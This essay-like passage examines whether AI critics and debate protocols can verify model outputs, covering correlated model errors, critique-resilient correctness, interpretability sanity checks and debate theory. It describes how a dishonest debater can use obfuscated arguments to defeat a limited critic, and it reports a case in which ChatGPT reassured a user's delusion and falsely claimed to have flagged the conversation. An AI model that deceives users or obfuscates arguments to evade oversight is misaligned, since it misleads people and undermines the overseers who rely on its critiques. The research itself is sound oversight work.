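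In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models gave the same wrong answers on two public multiple-choice leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13 and 33 per cent of the time. Part of the overlap may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But one Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to over 99 per cent of the questions that both missed. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after controlling for company, architecture and size.

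*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are after correcting for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if their mistakes are independent. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, then divide the remainder by the largest value it could have. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

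They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent correct. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

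A model might still recognise an error it would have made itself once it sees it written out, so evidence about models' verdicts is more relevant than evidence about their answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), the nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges of the same accuracy. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these errors may be defensible. But Kohli also found the equivalent of about two independent judges on a set of paired responses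 with fixed correct answers.

Developers often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a critic from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models with downloadable weights, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9. The gain is small because, under the formula, the correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest come from each model's own error rate. A more accurate critic may therefore help more than a less similar one.

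Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, provides similar evidence from a small experiment with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also had to discard one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain, which is another reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

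These correlations don't determine *b*. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of error and three critics. In one case, all three critics miss the first kind, and each also misses a different one of the other three. Each critic then misses half of the errors, and each pair misses a quarter together, as independent critics would, but a quarter of the errors escape all three critics. In another case, all three catch the first kind, and each catches a different one of the other three. The individual miss rates and pairwise correlations are the same, but no error escapes all three critics, so *b* is zero.

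Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures the corresponding quantity for answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2 per cent of the questions, more than twice the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. This shows that measuring critics two at a time can badly underestimate how much they all miss. But Chen's figure isn't an estimate of *b*, because a critic doesn't need to solve a problem to find a flaw in someone else's solution. The judge of the minimum problem, for example, never found the right answer but correctly upheld the objection to a wrong one. The figure also rests on only 17 questions, some of which better models will answer.

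### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Philosophers of science have described this limit in cases where the critic was an entire field. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), objected that they can only compare the theories someone has proposed, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To conclude that it is true, they would also need a reason to think the true theory was among those proposed.

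Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), argued from the historical record that scientists often fail to conceive of serious alternatives to their theories. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this account, children resemble their parents because the parents' bodies help to make them. According to Stanford, Darwin never conceived of the alternative that parent and child are alike because the same inherited material shaped both, even though the evidence of the time supported it about as well. Stanford finds the same pattern in later theories of heredity and concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

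Peter Lipton replied to van Fraassen that scientists can't be good at comparing theories unless their background beliefs are mostly true. Those beliefs were once candidates themselves, so the truth must have been among the candidates fairly often. This reply is reasonable in fields where we already know that scientists compare theories well. It is less convincing at the edge of a field, where nobody has an independent check on their comparisons.

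Mercury's orbit is an example of this limit. For decades, critics of Newton's theory had evidence against it but lacked the alternative theory that made the evidence decisive, so many looked for a missing planet. A critic reading a false proof can likewise lack the one idea that would expose it. Researchers can estimate how often critics miss errors by planting some, as Song did, but they can only plant errors that someone has thought of. The estimate is a poor guide to errors no one has thought of, which are the most likely to belong to *b*.

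### Critique-resilient correctness

Marro and colleagues tried to base a usable standard of correctness on survival alone. They call an answer *critique-resilient* if a given set of critics, with a given judge and budget, produces no valid objection that the answer is wrong or that the question is badly posed. The label holds only for those critics, that judge and that budget. The standard works best in fields such as mathematics, where a critic can usually demonstrate an error in a short excerpt.

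Their experiment used eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Phi 4, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale. Each model wrote one question and a solution in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for 352 questions in total. The other seven models tried to answer each question, giving 2,464 question-answer pairs. The models first criticised and revised their own work for up to five rounds.

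Each pair then went through two stages. In the first, the answering model could object to the question or to the author's own solution, and if the judges upheld the objection, the question was dropped. This rule stops an author from winning with an impossible question. In the second stage, the author either accepted the other model's answer or stated an objection. The two models could then argue for up to five turns each, and the models not involved in the case voted. A unanimous vote was final. Otherwise the case went to people with master's or doctoral degrees in mathematics or computer science, who could use any tools, including language models. The human work took about 90 hours.

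After the first stage, 1,897 pairs remained. In 78 of them, the answering model produced no answer. The models that wrote the questions accepted 1,201 of the other 1,819 answers and objected to 618. In the end, 1,226 answers survived, only 25 of them after an objection. The definition allows for a set of critics, but each answer faced only one, the model that wrote the question. If that model had made the same mistake in its own solution, it would probably have accepted the wrong answer, and the results on shared errors suggest that models make the same mistake more often than chance would predict.

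### Why a good ranking doesn't make the survivors true

Marro and colleagues used the wins and losses to rate the models, much as chess federations rate players. In their statistical model, an answer's chance of surviving rises with the strength of the model that wrote it and falls with the difficulty of the question. They compared the resulting ranking with the models' scores on three mathematics competitions that have answer keys. The rank correlations were 0.85, 0.83 and 0.82, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

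These correlations show that the protocol can separate strong models from weak ones, but they add little evidence that it can do more, because the eight models fall into two groups that are far apart. On one of the competitions, the four strongest models scored between 89 and 96 per cent, and the four weakest between 6 and 20. A procedure that separated the two groups and then ordered the models within each group at random would achieve an average rank correlation of 0.76.

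Even a perfect ranking of models by survival rate would be weak evidence about individual answers. Suppose a weak critic lets 90 per cent of true answers and 80 per cent of false answers survive. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time then has 89 per cent of its answers survive, and a model that is right 10 per cent of the time has 81 per cent survive. With enough questions, survival rates would rank any number of models correctly by accuracy. Yet only 11 per cent of the less accurate model's surviving answers would be true, barely more than the 10 per cent before criticism. The ranking only requires true answers to survive more often than false ones, but the chance that a surviving answer is true also depends on how much more often they survive.

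The critics in the experiment were clearly better than this, since they defeated hundreds of answers. But most of the surviving answers probably came from strong models, whose mistakes are harder to find, and a low *f* on GPT-3.5's errors doesn't imply a low *f* on the stronger models' errors.

Marro and colleagues report two further checks. In the first, ratings based on some of the questions predicted 92 per cent of the outcomes on the others, compared with 65 per cent for a guess from the overall rate. But the ratings predicted whether an answer would survive, not whether it was true. In the second, the rankings stayed nearly the same when language models, even GPT-3.5, replaced the human adjudicators. This is encouraging evidence that ruling on a specific objection is easier than solving the problem. However, the humans had ruled on only 61 claims in the main experiment, and no adjudicator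 can correct a false answer that nobody objected to.

A direct test would be to have experts check a random sample of the 1,201 accepted answers in full. If they checked 100 and found no errors, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of the accepted answers were false. But adversarial critique is meant for problems too hard for people to check in full. For those problems, the experts would have to assume that the critics miss errors no more often than they did on the easier ones.

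## Telling real patterns from imagined ones by argument

In the minimum problem, the critic could show on paper that a step was false. Other outputs report a pattern in data, such as a link between a diet and a disease. Even if the observer recorded everything honestly and did the arithmetic correctly, the pattern may be imagined, an accident of the data or of how it was collected. A critic who only reads the report may then find no error.

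### A description shorter than the data

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when a pattern is real and not merely apparent. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which produces five black bars. A program then adds random noise. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Someone who has noticed the bars can send a short description of them and then list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data in full, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

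Information theory gives the size of the saving. If noise reverses 1 per cent of the dots, an efficient code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions. If noise reverses a quarter of them, the code needs about 730 bits, and if noise reverses half, the code needs all 900 and the pattern is gone. Image files also compress less as noise increases. The website Geometry Matters shows six 65 KB pictures with increasing noise, which compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

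A real pattern also helps people predict data they haven't seen. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both can get rich, and Jones says of his pattern, "If it were an illusion, I'd be broke." So a critic who finds a better description of some data hasn't shown that the pattern first described was imaginary. The philosopher James McAllister calls Dennett's two criteria economy of description and projectability.

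*Apophenia* is the tendency to see patterns that aren't there. The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word in 1958 for an early stage of schizophrenia, but writers now use it for an ordinary human habit. The lawyer Ralph Losey, for example, used it in 2025 when he tested whether ChatGPT could tell real patterns from illusory ones.

An imagined pattern can seem to pass the first criterion if someone looks at the picture and then invents a code that gives it a very short name. Dennett rules this out by requiring a code that can name every possible picture, which makes most names as long as the full list. In any code fixed in advance, fewer than one random picture in 500 can be shortened by 10 bits or more. A short description is therefore good evidence only if its author didn't choose the code to suit the data, and a critic can rarely tell from a finished report how many descriptions the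 author tried. The second criterion avoids this difficulty because nobody can fit a description to dots that haven't appeared yet.

### Taking away the prism

In the spring of 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after Nancy, where his university was. The rays supposedly made a small spark or a phosphorescent screen slightly brighter. Hundreds of papers followed, 26 of them by Blondlot, according to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*. Many physicists objected that they could see no effect, and believers replied that the objectors' eyes weren't sensitive enough.

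The American physicist Robert Wood visited a laboratory in France in the summer of 1904 and described what he saw in a letter to *Nature*, which Kook Science's *N-ray* reprints. His hosts passed N-rays through a slit about 3 mm wide and an aluminium prism, and reported bright and dark lines less than 0.1 mm apart. Wood was surprised that such a wide beam could produce such fine detail. They told him this was one of the rays' "inexplicable and astounding" properties. His objection was good, but people who believe in an unknown radiation can always answer such an objection by giving the radiation another unusual property.

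Wood then removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept finding the lines in the same places. In another demonstration, a steel file held near the eyes supposedly made a dim clock face clearer. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood, which in theory gave off no N-rays, and the observer still saw the improvement. Weak eyes could explain missing a real effect, but not seeing the effect of a prism that was no longer there.

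The observers could still excuse some failures. Wood asked them three times whether the prism pointed left or right, and they were wrong every time, which they blamed on fatigue. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight, so this result alone couldn't rule out a very faint effect. But if the observers had seen the rays well enough to be right 95 per cent of the time, they would have got all three wrong only one time in 8,000.

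*Nature* published the letter on 29 September 1904, and within months almost nobody believed in N-rays, though Blondlot still did and continued to work on them for years. One afternoon of tests in which the observer didn't know whether the apparatus was complete had done more to discredit N-rays than about eighteen months of objections.

### Nine experiments on precognition

In 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. In the first, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the side only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce a result that high in about one in a hundred such experiments.

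Bem's paper passed peer review at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal. Few scientists believed it, but an author quoted in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* notes that Bem used the same procedures and statistical tools as many other social psychologists. Reviewers who rejected his methods would have had to reject much of their own field's work. They could have dismissed the conclusion as physically impossible, probably correctly, but by the same argument they would also have dismissed a true discovery that overturned known physics.

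Critics suggested instead that researchers in this field had tried several analyses and published the ones that gave positive results. If someone tests five kinds of picture separately, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a positive result by luck alone, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. But the critics could show only that this might have happened in Bem's experiments, not that it had.

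New data could do more than argument. In *Failing the Future*, Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) repeated another of Bem's experiments three times, with 150 participants in total. Participants took a surprise memory test on 48 words and then practised half of them. Bem had found that people remembered more of the words they were about to practise. Ritchie and colleagues registered their plans in advance and found no effect. Bem's defenders could point to *Feeling the future*, a meta-analysis of 90 experiments, and their opponents replied that pooling biased experiments gives a biased average.

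Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to end this exchange by settling the arguments before collecting data. A panel of 15 researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it revised the plan for repeating his first experiment until they agreed it was sound. The results went straight into a public archive as participants produced them, so nobody could secretly choose among analyses. Participants were right 49.89 per cent of the time. Because both sides had approved the test, neither could easily blame an unwelcome result on its design.

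Even a careful test on new data can mislead. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) tested Bem's effect with 26,483 participants. The first study didn't confirm the effect, but participants guessed slightly worse than chance, at 49.48 per cent correct. The researchers then predicted that this would happen again and ran 127,000 new trials. The prediction succeeded, with 49.65 per cent correct, a result that luck would produce in only about one in 77 studies. In a third study, with 217,800 trials, the figure was 50.07 per cent and the effect had disappeared. Walleczek and colleagues think the second result was probably a false positive. They also ran sessions in which a random number generator produced the guesses. A generator can't foresee anything, so a score reliably different from 50 per cent would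 have meant a fault in the procedure.

### Continental drift

In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Nobody can test this by rerunning the Earth's history with the continents held still. But the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and rock formations and fossils on one side of the Atlantic continue on the other. Wegener compared this to matching the edges of a torn newspaper and then finding that the lines of print also match. This is a good argument by Dennett's second criterion, because the edges can be matched without using the print.

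Most experts rejected continental drift for about fifty years. Some explained the fossils by proposing land bridges that had since sunk into the ocean. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated in the 1920s that the forces Wegener had suggested, such as the tides, were far too weak to move a continent. Wegener had also relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving many metres a year, when the true rate is a few centimetres.

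Jeffreys was right about the forces, and critics were right to doubt the measurements. These objections refuted Wegener's mechanism and speeds, but not his claim that the continents had moved. Similarly, a solution's final answer may be correct even when an objection to its reasoning is sound. By 1931, the geologist Arthur Holmes had suggested a better mechanism, in which slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust carry the continents, but he had little direct evidence for it.

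The decisive evidence for continental drift came from the sea floor. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews argued in 1963 that if new crust forms at ocean ridges and moves outwards on both sides, it should record each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools. The magnetic stripes on one side of a ridge should then mirror those on the other. A South Pacific survey published in 1966 found an almost perfect mirror image, and most geologists accepted drift within a few years. The stripes could easily have failed to match, and Wegener hadn't used them to form his theory.

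Continental drift was wrongly rejected for half a century. A critic who accepts only patterns with a known mechanism will let through fewer imagined ones, but will also reject real ones that nobody can explain yet. This lowers the survival rate of true claims as well as false ones, so the likelihood ratio may not rise, and surviving the stricter test may be no stronger evidence that a claim is true.

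### Fifty requests for a reality check

In May 2025, a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking with it and came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break encryption and make objects levitate. Hill and Freedman (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens*, report that he asked more than 50 times whether the theory was real, and that ChatGPT's replies reassured him each time. He contacted security agencies, and his health and work suffered. He stopped believing in the theory only after he described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that it wasn't real.

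If a chatbot gives the same reassurance whether a theory is true or false, each answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even fifty favourable answers add no evidence that the theory is true. The answers also came from a conversation that already contained many hours of agreement. Brooks even had reason to think that outsiders were involved, because ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told him that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, found this when he analysed the transcript, as Beatrice Nolan (2025) reports in *Fortune*'s Chinese edition.

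Gemini was a better critic mainly because it had no part in producing the theory. Its verdict would still have been weak evidence if it dismissed every ambitious theory, since it would then reject true and false ones equally often. Pressing the first chatbot harder doesn't help either, because models sometimes give up correct answers when users challenge them.

The theory's supposed applications offered a much better test. If a formula breaks encryption, someone else can encrypt a short message, keep the key, and check whether the formula recovers the text. The result doesn't depend on anyone's enthusiasm, and it is easy to say beforehand what would count as failure. When someone asks for criticism without specifying such a result, the chatbot can answer with general praise.

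Brooks's experience was extreme, but many people have had a milder version of it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, warned that many more people had been fooled in this way than had made real breakthroughs. It advised people to check their ideas, for example with a leading model they hadn't yet discussed them with. The advice is sensible, and the warning was fair when the post appeared. As models make more real discoveries, however, a larger share of such claims will be true, and people who dismiss them all will reject more true ones.

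### Good explanations of untrained networks

Researchers who study the inside of language models face a similar problem. For each word of input, a model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network trained to approximate each list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, or *feature*, stands for something the model has learned, such as legal terminology.

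A dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, so researchers have another language model read passages in which a feature was active and write a short explanation of it. To score the explanation, they give a model passages with some words marked, and the model uses the explanation to judge which marks show where the feature was really active. This seems like a fair test because the explanation is short and has to predict the feature's activity.

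Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the procedure on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, explanations for the random version scored about as well as those for the trained version. In smaller models, the trained versions had a clearer lead. When Heap and colleagues instead fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, the scores fell to around chance.

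The explanations of the random models weren't necessarily wrong. Even a random network produces similar activations each time it is given the same word, so a feature can respond to a single word, and "active on the word *file*" is then a short and accurate description of it. By Dennett's definition, this is a real pattern, but it comes from the text and not from anything the network learned. A critic who checked each explanation could correctly approve them all and still miss the error in the conclusion people drew from the scores.

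Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as it should if those layers represent more abstract ideas, but it didn't grow in the random models. The researchers didn't conclude that the features of trained models are meaningless.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a reply based on a similar comparison. Autoencoders for a trained model did only slightly better than those for a random one on automated explanations, but much better on most measures that use human-labelled data, such as whether a few features are enough to identify a given concept. So the problem seemed to lie mostly in the explanation scores.

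A later control casts doubt on some of the other measures too. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but fixed part of the autoencoder at random values or held it close to them. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.69 on identifying concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. In artificial data with known features, three of the four standard designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

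The artificial data are the stronger evidence, because Korznikov and colleagues knew the right answer for them. The partly random autoencoders are a less complete control, because the rest of each one could still learn. In one version, every dictionary item had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction. Random directions in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so that limit still leaves considerable room to learn.

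Researchers have since used such controls to choose between measures of interpretability. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations for an image model. Some measures barely separated the three, and one gave the untrained autoencoder the highest score. The paper proposes measures that match features to concepts people have labelled. Only these and one other measure clearly separated the trained autoencoders from both controls.

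*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper points out that this correction removes the easy cases, but in harder ones an effect is large compared with chance and no larger than in a randomised network. Heap and colleagues' results are a harder case. Their explanations easily beat the noise control, and only the comparison with a random network showed that they weren't evidence of learning.

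### What argument can do before the data arrive

The best defence of argument is that somebody had to think of each of these controls. Wood's letter proposes one that he worked out without an experiment. His hosts had photographs in which N-rays seemed to brighten a spark. Wood noticed that the spark's brightness varied by about 25 per cent anyway, and that the experimenter moved the photographic plate by hand every five seconds, knowing which exposure was supposed to come out brighter. Holding the plate a fraction of a second longer on one side could produce the whole effect. N-rays supposedly couldn't pass through water, so Wood proposed taking a dozen or more photographs through two sealed screens, one containing wet paper and the other dry, with someone else choosing the screen. He also said which result would decide between N-rays and his own explanation.

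Argument alone can also refute a claim that contradicts itself or rests on a plainly wrong analysis, as with the uncorrected tests on the salmon. Argument is still needed after a claim has passed its controls, because several explanations may fit the same network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which more than one internal pathway could produce a behaviour by itself. Comparison with a randomised network can't show which explanation is right. Someone has to think of the alternatives and find an intervention for which they predict different results.

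Controls can also measure how good the critics are. Suppose a model reports one pattern in each of 200 data sets whose outcomes someone has secretly shuffled, and its critics accept 30 of the patterns. Shuffling breaks any real link with the outcomes, so all 200 patterns are imaginary and the critics' rate of false survival is 15 per cent. Unlike planting errors, this method doesn't require anyone to think of the mistakes in advance. But the estimate doesn't cover every kind of error. If a hospital tests its sickest patients with one particular machine, the machine's readings may predict deaths for reasons unrelated to what it measures. Shuffling the deaths would remove that pattern, but the critics would still have to work out what caused it in the real data.

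## The view that a well-designed contest makes truth the winning strategy

Robert Wood exposed N-rays because he was a good physicist who wanted to know whether they existed, but a model trained as a critic does whatever its training rewarded. Theorists of debate therefore look for rules that make being right the surest way to win, so that a critic trained only to win will still find real errors.

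*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a contest in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge awards the win to whichever model "said the most useful true thing". The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, because an opponent needs to refute only one part to discredit it.

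Two rules distinguish this game from a school debate or a trial. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so both may argue for the same answer. A debater who refutes any one of the opponent's points wins, however good the rest were. Irving and colleagues compare the game to Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch another champion answer it, follow the game to the end and count the score.

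### A dispute about sixteen numbers

One of their examples, counting primes, shows how a judge can settle a question without doing the whole calculation. In a small version, a proposer claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The proposer must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The critic picks the half whose count it says is wrong, and the proposer must then split that half.

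| Claim in dispute | The proposer's split | True counts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes in 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 |
| 3 primes in 9–16 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 primes in 9–12 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 prime in 9–10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | neither is prime |

After four splits, the dispute is about whether 9 is prime. Because 9 equals 3 × 3, it is not prime, and the critic wins. The judge has checked four small additions and one number.

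The proposer could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but one of the counts had to be wrong, because two correct counts add up to a correct total. If the proposer had answered six and counted honestly, the critic would have had no wrong half to choose. For the numbers up to a billion, the full tree of ranges ends in a billion single numbers, but a debate follows only one path through it, which takes about 30 splits. However, the critic has to know which half is wrong at every split, and that takes a lot of computation for large ranges.

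### What perfect debaters could prove to a limited judge

The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of the question. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square. Suppose the judge is limited to polynomial time. On its own, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one debater can give it a solution to check, such as a completed sudoku grid, it can decide the problems in NP. If a second debater challenges the first, the judge can also learn whether a proposal stands up to the best reply, and further turns let it consider replies to replies.

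If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the judge can decide every problem in *PSPACE*. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is one of them, and so is working out who would win a perfectly played game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. In this idealised contest, every true answer survives and every false one fails, so survival would prove that an answer is true. The result depends on several assumptions:

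- Both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes.
- The judge follows a fixed procedure without making mistakes, and the designer can choose that procedure to suit the problem.
- The question has a definite answer, and the debate can run for as many turns as the problem requires.
- Nothing in the disputed process is random. If it included a thousand coin tosses, a dishonest proposer could report a thousand heads without any single toss looking wrong.

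Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment with an imperfect judge, a neural network trying to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. The liar had to name its false digit in advance. Without that rule, it could change its answer during the game, and the honest program won only 74.4 per cent of the time. Neither program could lie about a pixel, and both chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge, so the experiment didn't test whether training would produce honest debaters.

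### An argument that is wrong somewhere

The first assumption fails for any real critic. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. Even if neither debater can find the primes, both can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime without revealing its factors.

A dishonest proposer nevertheless claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,024 ranges and asserts separately that each range contains no factor. Exactly one assertion is false, since the smaller of the two primes must lie in one of the ranges. Both debaters know this, but neither knows which assertion is false. If the critic guesses, 1,023 times out of 1,024 the debate moves to a range that does not contain a factor. If the critic guesses correctly, the proposer splits that range too, and the critic has to guess again.

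In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported this problem after testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with reasonable effort. They don't think the RSA example would defeat debate, because an honest critic could explain that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. The judge would see why the critic's failure to find a factor proves nothing. In the physics debates, however, the dishonest arguments looked much more like honest ones.

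They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The proposer picks a statement A whose truth neither debater can determine, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. So exactly one is false, and the critic can only guess which. The proposer can split each assertion again by choosing further statements carefully. After ten rounds, 1,024 assertions support F, and only one of them is false.

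An honest proposer may need an equally long argument, in which a single wrong step would also ruin the conclusion. A dishonest critic can then insist that the argument contains a mistake without saying where. A judge who always sides with the proposer in such cases will accept obfuscated arguments, while one who always sides with the critic will reject true claims that need long arguments. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because almost every step in the false argument is correct too. In the physics debates, less than half of one honest argument contained about 30 claims, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single claim to reach the right verdict.

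The PSPACE result avoids this problem because it assumes a perfect critic, which could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters are limited, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. Theorists have since tried to make debate as useful as possible within that limit, and to find kinds of argument for which they can loosen it.

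### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by making the proposer write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic names one step, and the judge checks only that step.

If the argument has T steps, an honest debater on either side can win with slightly more than T steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. An honest critic only has to read through the argument until it reaches a bad step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the judge needs at most one human judgement, however long the argument is.

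Since people often disagree, a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose the proposer is a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes a study as flawed and states that three-quarters of people would agree. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

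The required sample grows with the square of K, a measure of how much small shifts in people's judgements can change the conclusion. It doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers on the disputed step, because it has to detect an error of one part in 600 in the stated probability. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the required sample grows than for planning an experiment.

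Another drawback is the length of the transcript. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay about this work, points out that a model may solve a problem with learned shortcuts that people can't judge. Human judgement and the model's work are both forms of computation, so a version that people can follow should exist, but it could be far too long to write.

Suppose the model takes 1,000 steps, and a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to follow each one. The complete transcript would have a million steps. Writing out the 1,000 large steps and expanding only the one the critic picks would reduce the total to 2,000. This requires the critic to know which large step is wrong, and a proposer can hide its error, as it did with the RSA ranges.

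### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the critic express uncertainty about where the flaw is. The proposer, called the *prover*, splits a claim into subclaims. The critic, called the *estimator*, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low.

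In each round, the prover scores points if the estimator's probabilities for the parts don't fit its earlier probability for the whole and the prover predicted the direction of the error. It loses points if it predicted the wrong direction. In the last round, the judge checks a small claim directly. The stakes rise every round, so an honest prover that catches a dishonest estimator late can still come out ahead.

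In the RSA example, the estimator can assign each range a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing a factor. For 1,023 of the ranges, this is wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It is badly wrong for the remaining range, but the prover can't identify that range. A prover can therefore gain very little from an error it can't locate.

An honest prover can always secure a positive score if it has a *stable* argument. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 of them seem to. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion instead required all 99 papers to be right, ρ would be 99.

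The protocol requires stability only so that true claims can win. An honest estimator can defeat any false argument, stable or unstable, but it may defeat an unstable true argument in the same way. The protocol therefore allows some true claims to be rejected so that false ones do not survive. It is particularly poorly suited to long mathematical proofs, because every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

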